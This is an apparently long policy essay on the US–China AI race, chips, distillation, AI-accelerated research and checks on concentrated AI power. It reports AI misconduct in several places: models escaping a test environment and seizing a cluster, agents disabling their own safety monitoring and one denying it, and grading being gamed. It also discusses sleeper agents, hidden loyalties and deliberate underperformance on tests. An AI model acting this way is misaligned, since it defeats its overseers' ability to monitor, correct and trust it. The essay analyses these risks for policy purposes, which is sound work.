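General test scores suggest a smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 10 to 15% on average over the year before last summer but by 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% by October.

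A small gap in average scores can hide a large one on difficult work. Suppose two models take a test with 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. If both answer all the easy questions, but one answers 8 hard ones and the other answers 2, they score 98 and 92. The second model trails by about 6% overall, although it solves only a quarter as many hard problems. A similar gap appeared in July, when British and American government testers measured the cyberattack abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

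Chinese labs have improved since then. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that in October a newer Moonshot model came within three points of the best American model on a general index, and that a DeepSeek model placed second in the world on a cybersecurity test.

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic published data on three such models in December, and the newest, from November, was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's own index. The American lead may therefore be larger than it looks, unless Chinese labs are holding back models that are just as far ahead of their public ones.

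### Chips and algorithms

The American lead in computing power is much bigger than the lead in models. In May, Anthropic cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. The Huawei figures leave out the foreign chips that Chinese labs buy, smuggle or rent, and the elevenfold estimate assumes tighter controls that were not yet in place.

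The value of an elevenfold advantage in compute depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors that AI companies' algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, a rival with equally good algorithms and an eleventh of the compute would need about 12.5 months to match today's best American model. If progress sped up to a hundredfold a year, the rival would need just over six months. Faster progress shortens the lead in months, but each month of lead then means a larger gap in ability.

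Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic's May paper, by contrast, said that most gains had historically come from more compute. The two statements may describe different periods, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But his figures weaken the argument that China can't train a frontier model without enormous numbers of chips.

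If a chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips could do 10^26 in less than four months. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that this would undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the strongest models may have used more. His figure also doesn't cover the many experiments a lab runs before it knows how to train such a model.

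Better algorithms can also make chips more valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design when training used 10^15 operations, and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. If that trend held at today's scale, a rival with an eleventh of the compute would get less than half as much benefit from the same invention. The experiments tested only one invention on tiny models, but they suggest that a country with few chips can't fully catch up by copying ideas.

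### Copying, smuggling and theft

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is the cheapest way to catch up. Anthropic says Chinese labs have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, and the committee was arguing for tougher policy, so neither is a neutral judge of how much distillation contributes to China's progress.

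Independent evidence gives some reason to think that a rival's answers are worth training on. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They didn't study distillation, but a stronger model's answers are a source of good data.

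A lab can distill only models it can query. Distillation therefore keeps Chinese labs close to the models American companies have released, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased ones.

Smuggling is also a large business. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that another route, through Malaysia, carried $3 billion worth of chips. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, ten times as many as in the training example above. Smuggling on this scale won't give China as much compute as America has, but it could supply a serious frontier lab.

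Since November 19, the US has required a license for advanced chips going into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule covers the overseas data centers that Anthropic complained about in May. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centers entirely. Such a slowdown would be strong evidence that controls can lengthen the lead. But the rule is only weeks old, and officials will have to work out who is really renting the computers.

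Stealing a model would save a rival much more work than distilling one. In the best-known theft case so far, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was working with Chinese firms. He took technical documents rather than a finished model. The think tank IFP recommends that US agencies agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that nobody yet has a proven way to stop a determined state from stealing them.

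A country that stole an AI model would still need chips to run it. With an eleventh of America's compute, China could run only about an eleventh as many copies of a stolen model, and Delaney thinks this might keep it from competing even with equally good AI. But if China could steal each new model soon after the leader trained it, the quality of its AI would never fall far behind. America's lead would then come mostly from having more compute, which is a much weaker basis for the entente than having AI that nobody else has.

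### How easily rivals could disrupt a project

Frontier data centers are difficult to hide or protect from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Commercial data centers have already become targets in war. Amazon said that in March 2026, during the Iran war, drones hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain.

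The attacks show that cheap weapons can damage commercial data centers and that a state will sometimes use them. MAIM may require China to be willing to attack American data centers in peacetime, which the attacks don't establish. They pose a more immediate problem for the entente, because the Emirates joined Pax Silica partly as a place to build data centers. Placing computing power in allied countries wins their support but can also put it within range of hostile neighbors.

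Cyber disruption looks even easier. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters, according to IFP. The models started inside OpenAI's systems, so a foreign spy would face more obstacles, but the incident still suggests weak security at a leading lab. In the AISI test in December, an attack on a well-built network cost $168.

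Sabotage can also do damage that lasts after the interruption ends. Delaney notes that if a rival tampered with a model, or merely claimed to have done so, the owner might no longer trust the model with military work. The owner could then be afraid to use its lead in AI, even if it kept that lead.

Stewart, however, describes research that found China more exposed than the United States to breakdowns in the chip supply chain. If each country cut off the other's supplies, America's relative lead might grow. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on the trailing state being able to hold the leader back.

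Kaplan's figures create another difficulty for MAIM, because smaller training runs could take place in smaller buildings that rivals would find harder to identify. But a project that replaced its researchers with hundreds of thousands of AI systems would still need a lot of hardware to run them, so the projects most important to stop under MAIM would probably remain visible targets.

### Whether a lead grows

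A lead could grow if the leader's better AI speeds up its research, which is the fear behind MAIM's red line on recursion. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, which evaluates AI models, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

METR also produced the best evidence that AI has already sped this research up. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and looking at internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

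The estimate is uncertain. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim about AI's share, the claim that matters most for whether the lead will grow.

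*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than twofold. Progress comes from both more training compute and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Software research needs both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the output without more compute for experiments takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates that AI sped up researchers by four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now, because they have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

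OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with a tenfold speedup. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

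If agents did 46% of a team's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the team would finish in 54% of the time, less than a twofold speedup. A tenfold speedup would require agents to do 90% of the work. The comparison is inexact because these are different companies and AI also helps people with tasks it can't finish alone. Still, it is a good reason to treat the higher estimates with caution. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so it might soon reach 90%.

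Measures of overall progress also conflict. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. METR has estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, has fallen four to ten times faster in 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that the abilities of OpenAI's models didn't improve at a similarly faster pace, so a speedup in one stage of development can fail to carry through to the finished product.

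Whether the process feeds on itself depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson describes models that capture this with a number, r:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If r is 1.25, doubling the research effort makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. The same chips can then do more than twice as much AI research, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.8, doubling the effort makes algorithms only about 1.7 times as efficient, so each round adds less than the one before.

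Companies may overestimate r because some algorithms work better with more compute and training runs have been growing. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new set of algorithms seems about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's, but only 2.5 times as efficient when tested at last year's scale. He considers a correction of this size small, but it would matter if r were close to 1. It would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, changing the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

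Even rapid acceleration doesn't guarantee a growing lead, because rivals may accelerate too. Suppose America is 8 months ahead and doubles its pace for a year while China's stays the same. Measured at the old pace, America makes 24 months of progress and China makes 12, so the lead grows to 20 months. If China reaches 1.8 times its old pace by copying American models and using AI in its own research, the lead grows only to about 10 months. Secrecy and access to chips therefore matter more as research speeds up. Pausing for safety also gives up more of the lead. If America stopped for two months while China moved at that faster pace, the lead would shrink by over three and a half months.

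### From a lead to world domination

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. By default, the project's governing board would decide whom the AI obeys. If the AI then improved rapidly into a superintelligence, the board could have an overwhelming advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. Other countries would have power only if the board chose to share it.

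Forethought doesn't claim that lasting dominance is the most likely outcome. It depends on progress being fast, continuing for a long time, and needing little help from outside the project. A private company is less likely to achieve it, because its own government could take it over by force. Foreign governments might also stop a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking parts unless they got the model weights too.

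This last check would be weaker against the arrangements that some doctrines recommend. If a coalition included the whole chip supply chain, fewer outsiders could withhold anything it needed. Forethought still prefers a coalition to a single government, because the other members could resist a member that turned authoritarian. But if the members agreed with one another, or if one of them gained control of the AI, the rest of the world would have less power to object.

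Nuclear weapons are the strongest obstacle to world domination. China has roughly 600 warheads. If a superintelligence had a 99% chance of disabling each one, about six would survive on average, and the chance of disabling all of them would be about 0.2%. A 90% chance of disabling them all would require a success rate above 99.98% for each warhead. These figures assume the attempts are independent, and a weakness shared by every missile would change them completely. But a government would have to be extraordinarily confident in such a plan before trying it.

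Delaney also distinguishes between being able to dominate a rival and being able to do so without great loss or risk. A country might be sure of beating China and still decide that the lost trade and the risk to its own cities weren't worth it. This gives rivals some reassurance, but their safety would then depend on how much the leading country valued domination.

Factories and armies also take time to build, as Bauschard and Mazarr argue. The power gained from a one-year lead depends heavily on how fast AI can expand industry. If the leader's automated factories double their output every year, they will produce twice as much by the end of the lead, but if output doubles every three months, they will produce 16 times as much. Nobody has shown that AI can build factories that quickly, and construction still has to wait for concrete to set and mines to open. Until someone does, a lead of a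 few months in AI models is weak evidence of a coming advantage in war.

Anthropic's May paper describes AI competition as an ongoing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won. An ongoing contest seems the better description if industry grows slowly or rivals can keep copying. Forethought's scenario becomes plausible only if AI progress stays both very fast and very concentrated.

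### Control over the winner's own AI

All of this assumes that the winner can control its AI, which Tegmark thinks nobody knows how to do.

The evidence from the second half of 2026 was worrying. According to IFP, Anthropic and AISI have reported incidents similar to the one at OpenAI in July, though less serious. In October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

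None of these agents tried to take over the world, and the companies found out what had happened. But a lab automating its research would rely heavily on monitoring, because its AI systems would do far more work than people could review. Agents that sometimes switch off the monitoring are therefore a serious problem for such a lab, even if they mean no harm.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, went much further in Toronto in November, saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He worries that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. A system that works around restrictions to finish its task is what we would expect if his explanation is right, but the incidents so far don't prove his forecast.

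Racing can reduce a country's chance of a good outcome even if it improves its chance of building superintelligence first. Suppose a careful country has a 50% chance of being first and a 90% chance of controlling the system if it is. Its chance of doing both is 45%. Racing might raise its chance of being first to 70% but lower its chance of control to 60%. Its chance of doing both would then fall to 42%, and its own project would be much more likely to cause a catastrophe. How a government should choose also depends on how carefully its rival would build the system and how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be.

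### What the evidence favors

The entente's lead is real but shorter and less secure than its plan requires. The November chip rule could lengthen it, and American companies could slow distillation by restricting access to their best models. Theft of model weights would do much more damage than distillation, because the coalition would lose the exclusive technology it wants to offer its members. It would also weaken the case for a government project, since better security is the main argument for having one. A merged project that couldn't keep its weights from China would have concentrated domestic power without gaining much advantage abroad.

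Data centers are vulnerable, which supports MAIM's claim that rivals could interfere with a bid for dominance. But this doesn't show that the leader would give up, and China's position is weaker than the doctrine suggests because it depends more on fragile chip supplies. MAIM also serves little purpose if the lead stays small, because a state that trails by six months and keeps catching up has no need to risk a war.

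A small, short-lived lead favors pluralism, at least among states, because several countries can have comparable AI and nobody has to trust one of them with permanent control. It would still be unsafe to give everyone a model that could help them build a biological weapon. If recursive self-improvement begins to widen the gap, pluralists will need a way to detect this before companies release their strongest models.

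## Can concentrated control of AI be held to account?

A government or coalition with a decisive lead in AI could use it against its own people as well as its rivals. Supporters of the entente and of a government AGI project generally assume that courts, legislatures and voters would prevent this, while pluralists don't want to rely on them. The choice between risking misuse by many people and risking failure at the center depends partly on whether these checks would work.

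### How AI weakens existing checks

Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people who might refuse a dictator's orders, and this worry applies to elected leaders too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

The simplest way to stage a coup with AI is to use systems that openly obey one leader. A president who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to insist that military AI follow his orders. If war seems close, the AI's designers may not have time to decide whether it should obey him or the law when the two conflict. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

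Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, each with an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5%. If copies of a single AI model replace the officers, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance is close to 90%. Real officers watch what the others do, so 0.5% is too low, but a plotter still has to win over many separate people.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might order the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually control weapons. In 2025, this would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed, but once AI does the research, few colleagues may be left to notice. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until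 they can act on them, though Forethought describes deception by today's models as basic and easy to detect.

The last danger is that a few people could have AI that nobody else can use. With much better help in hacking, weapons design and political strategy, they could outmaneuver everyone who might stop them. They could also conceal their advantage by telling the AI to do badly on outside tests.

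A leader might escape accountability without a coup. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI would let them investigate every opponent for every minor offense. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens' work, which could make it less accountable, as oil revenue has done to some governments.

These dangers all require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and open and hidden loyalties matter most once governments and armies rely on it. Forethought also expects public pressure for AI that follows the law. Hidden loyalty is the most speculative danger, because methods for detecting it may improve as fast as methods for hiding it. Open loyalty seems more likely, since a leader could ask for it in public and many people would think it reasonable.

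### What a single project removes

A coup would still be possible with several competing AI companies, but a single project would make one easier. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought point out that a company's rivals have the expertise to recognize misconduct and a reason to expose it. With one project, few outsiders could tell if something was wrong.

Competition gives the public better AI because companies that need customers try to sell good products early and cheaply, while a monopoly can keep its best systems to itself. A government also has limited attention, so it would probably work more closely with a single project than with each of five. The project and the government would then be less able to check each other.

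A well-designed centralized project could try to make up for the loss of competition by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publishing what its AI can do, and accepting a ban on political lobbying or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that such rules are easier to abandon than competition is. A company with rivals loses customers if it stops offering good products, while a monopoly that stops sharing its models loses nothing right away and may be too powerful for objections to affect it by the time anyone raises them.

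Competition can also end if companies merge or one pulls far ahead. But that usually requires buying or beating organizations that want to survive, whereas whoever controls an access rule may be able to revoke it just by signing a document.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute tested how independent a private lab can be from its government. The most detailed public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

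American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

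Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. He said the Pentagon had other suppliers and none of them would ever hold a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

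Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. The formal designation reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying they were "very close". By April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

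The Pentagon has good reasons to buy from another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that it was free to do so. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for any exception to the two bans. A commander could reasonably find that intolerable, and voters can't remove a chief executive who makes the wrong decision. But these reasons don't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

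Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, so its case rested on distrust of the company.

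On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges in the majority had seemed sympathetic to the Pentagon in May, when they suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough for the blacklisting (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Their opinion holds that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility (as summarized in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

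The case was still open in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain. Judge Lin's ruling went against the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

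The dispute shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a lab without owning it. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order. But Anthropic could still refuse, explain itself in public and sue, and it kept building models that the government wanted. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company. In a merged national project, staff could have protested or resigned, but no separate company could have refused.

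Competition also helped the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. When several labs want the same contract, the government can choose whichever one asks for the fewest restrictions, so having several suppliers limits the power of each lab more than it limits the power of the government.

### Rules and refusals

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It still thinks they would help, partly because many people seize power only when they see an easy chance. This seems right, but safeguards also have to work against someone determined to get around them.

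Separation of powers is the oldest safeguard, but the Pentagon dispute shows how an official can follow its procedures without much substance. One of the laws Hegseth used required him to state in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to notify Congress. His letter to Anthropic included the statement, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record, or in his letters to Congress, about which alternatives he had considered. A rule like this works only if a judge is willing to check whether the official's statement is supported, and the appeals court, applying the other law, was much more willing to trust Hegseth's judgment.

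Forethought would also divide control over military AI, so that no one person could command enough of it for a coup. Important orders might need approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto. This is harder to evade than a reporting rule if the weapons can't operate without every approval. But a president who appoints all the officials can choose people who will approve.

AI could also refuse illegal orders. In his June essay, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons answer to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. If training them to do this worked, the similarity between copies would become an advantage. In the example of the 50 officers, a model with a 0.1% chance of obeying an illegal order would be safer than the people it replaced.

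A leader with full control of the model could retrain it, though, or use a version without the training. He could also try thousands of justifications for a coup on a private copy until one worked, without the risk of exposure he would face in asking a general to join. To prevent this, someone else would have to control changes to the model and keep records of how people use it.

An AI that refused only illegal orders would still help with abuses that the law allows. For example, the government can currently buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk for surveillance. Amodei wants to close this loophole and ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police. The ban is simple enough that people who saw armed drones over an American city would know something was wrong without knowing who had ordered them or why. A leader could still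 ignore the ban in an emergency, so it would help most if there were enough soldiers and police officers to resist.

### Audits and off switches

Independent auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties before it is deployed. Forethought proposes giving them access to the model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the code used to train it. If a hidden loyalty had to pass through five generations of AI, and the audit of each generation had an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance of catching it at least once would be 97%. But if every audit used the same method, and that method couldn't detect that kind of loyalty, all five would miss it.

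The project might also have much better AI than its auditors, and it could show them one model while using another. The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests how hard auditing the project would be. The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for use, yet Michael still described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Judge Lin noted that the government hadn't explained why its testing would miss them. If the Pentagon can't be sure about a supplier's model after testing it, a small audit office would have trouble with a government project that didn't want the audit to succeed.

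Amodei suggests that a court or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. The switch would have to be built in from the start. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only a promise in a contract, because the company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and couldn't change or shut down a model once it was in use. A court order might have no more effect than that promise if the government controlled every machine needed to carry it out.

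The switch creates its own danger. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, and a switch would let whoever held it do the same. A court is a much more legitimate holder than a company, but an enemy could still try to hack the switch. It might be safer to require several judges to act together, or to limit the switch to weapons inside the country. Courts would also have to move faster than usual, because a coup could be over in a day, and Judge Lin's August ruling came six months after Trump's order.

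### Sharing access and votes

Sharing powerful AI with other institutions is a harder check to evade, because the holder can't easily take back what others already have. Forethought would ideally like the public to have access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. If that were too dangerous, it would want at least auditors, legislators and many people inside the project to have access. Advanced hacking and weapons design abilities would stay restricted. This compromise makes sense, but the restricted abilities are also among the most useful for a coup.

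Amodei proposes a related right for citizens facing adverse government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory penalty, to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This could help a great deal in an ordinary case, where a good lawyer can find the flaw in an official's argument. The right would be hard to enforce if the government kept its best model secret. An equally capable model also wouldn't give a citizen equal resources. If an agency ran 10,000 copies and a defendant ran 10, the agency could still overwhelm the defendant with investigations and paperwork.

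American officials could easily break the voting rules in Forethought's international plan if they could run the model without their partners. The plan's split weights and kill switches would help only until someone assembled a full copy on computers beyond the partners' reach. Enforcing the rules therefore requires inspectors who can find such a copy and partners who would act on the inspectors' findings.

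None of these measures is strong enough alone, and several share the weakness that the holder controls the machines. The best ones give other parties control of something physical or technical before the AI becomes decisive. Safeguards that depend on the holder's continued cooperation are still useful against a careless or opportunistic leader, but they are a poor reason to accept a monopoly.

### Concentration inside companies

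Keeping AI in private hands doesn't solve the problem of concentrated control. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on one difficult science test, and it expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects further. A chief executive may be able to demand unrestricted access to the company's best models, and will need fewer employees who might object once AI does most of the research.

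Amodei, who runs one of these companies, worries that it isn't safe to entrust such capable AI entirely to governments or to companies. He cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state. He wants outside regulation and more separation of power inside AI companies than businesses usually have. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

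A trust can question an executive who would otherwise answer only to shareholders. But it needs to know what the company's strongest models can do and who is using them, and it has little power over an executive who hides this information. Regulators have the same problem, although they can demand records and punish a company for lying. Laws requiring companies to disclose their internal models would therefore make both kinds of oversight more useful.

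### How the four doctrines compare

A merged government project is the hardest to hold to account, since no rival company would be left to expose abuse. Supporters can point out that governments, unlike companies, answer to voters. This is an advantage in normal times, but it helps much less if the danger is a leader who intends to stop answering to voters.

The entente would be easier to hold to account because it keeps several labs and several governments. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could refuse to sell it chips or chipmaking machines. Such a refusal would take effect slowly, since installed chips would keep running. It would also be weakest against the United States, which has the leading labs.

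Open-source pluralism provides the most independent check, because people who have downloaded a model don't need anyone's permission to keep using it. A newspaper could analyze government records even if every AI company cut it off. But open weights don't come with the chips needed to run them at scale. If a newspaper has 100 chips and a government has a million, the government can do about 10,000 times as much work with the same model. This advantage matters less for finding one damaging document than for watching a whole population or attacking thousands of computers. Pluralists who want a balance of power therefore need to spread computing power as well as models.

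MAIM isn't designed to restrain governments at home, though its red line on recursion might prevent some coups as a side effect. Hidden loyalties are easiest to insert when AI builds new AI with no people watching, and rivals would threaten to stop that kind of research. But they would do so to protect themselves, and they might accept a foreign dictator who didn't cross that red line.

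## Combining the doctrines and keeping later choices open

Governments and AI companies rarely follow a single doctrine. In 2026, the US government combined several within about three months. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Meanwhile, the Energy Department was expanding the Genesis Mission, the government's own AI program. On November 19, an American rule limiting China's access to chips in overseas data centers took effect, and President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, where they discussed AI safety.

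Companies mix doctrines too. In July, OpenAI signed the open letter in favor of open weights and endorsed a statement in support of tools to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic wants a long lead over China and a crackdown on distillation, but it says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his blog.

Hedging makes sense when nobody knows what the balance will be once AI matures. Some measures, such as air filters and faster software patching in hospitals, fit any doctrine because they protect people no matter who leads in AI, but other measures undermine one another.

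### Where the doctrines collide

Under MAIM's reasoning, the lead that the entente seeks will invite sabotage. In *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), Bessent warns that if China pulled away from America on AI, "nothing else would matter." A Chinese official who believed the same about an American lead would accept enormous risks to prevent it. If so, more effective export controls are also more dangerous. A lead of a few months might be too small to provoke an attack, but Anthropic wants a lead of one to two years.

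A merged government project would give rivals a single target. Supporters of MAIM might see some advantage in this, since foreign spies could watch one project more easily than five. But a country that merged its labs would have no second project to fall back on after an attack.

Open weights shorten any lead. If an American company published its best model six months after finishing it, a rival with enough chips could run a model no more than six months behind that company's best, however strict the export controls were. Bessent's case for open models starts from the complaint that Chinese firms distill closed American ones, but publishing the weights would give those firms the models without any need to distill them. His policy makes more sense if the aim is to win users around the world with models well behind the frontier. Even those models weaken nonproliferation, because terrorists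 can download them too.

The doctrines also conflict over security, because measures that keep out thieves remove the vulnerability that MAIM relies on. As a compromise, a government could protect the weights but leave the power lines and cooling systems exposed.

### Which steps can be undone

When doctrines conflict and the evidence is poor, it helps to know which mistakes people could correct later. For example, a company that keeps a model private can still publish it, but it can't undo publication.

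On paper, a legislature could abolish a central AI authority with one vote, but the vote would only work if the authority obeyed it. The authority would also control much of the evidence about whether the danger had passed, and its officials would probably believe sincerely that the world still needed them.

Washington could lift its export controls in a day, but that would not undo the chip industry China is building in response. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a license, because China was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it does catch up, the controls will stop working, and offering to lift them will no longer give Washington leverage in a negotiation.

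A country can rebuild a sabotaged data center, but the precedent would remain. If one government attacked another's AI project in peacetime and got away with it, others could cite the case to justify their own attacks. Every government would also start hiding and hardening its projects, which might make later attacks more difficult.

These differences are a reason to try the reversible steps first. However, reversible steps often reassure rivals less, because a government that can quickly drop a promise gives up little by making it.

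### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to delay the choice between centralization and pluralism. Suppose the mature balance is equally likely to favor defense or offense. Pluralism is worth 100 if the balance favors defense and 0 if it favors offense, while centralization is worth 60 either way. Waiting to find out reduces the value of the outcome by 10. Let r be the probability that a central authority hands back its power if the balance favors defense.

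| Choice | If defense wins | If offense wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralism now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Centralization now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, then choose correctly | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Wait under central control | 50 + 40r | 50 | 50 + 20r |

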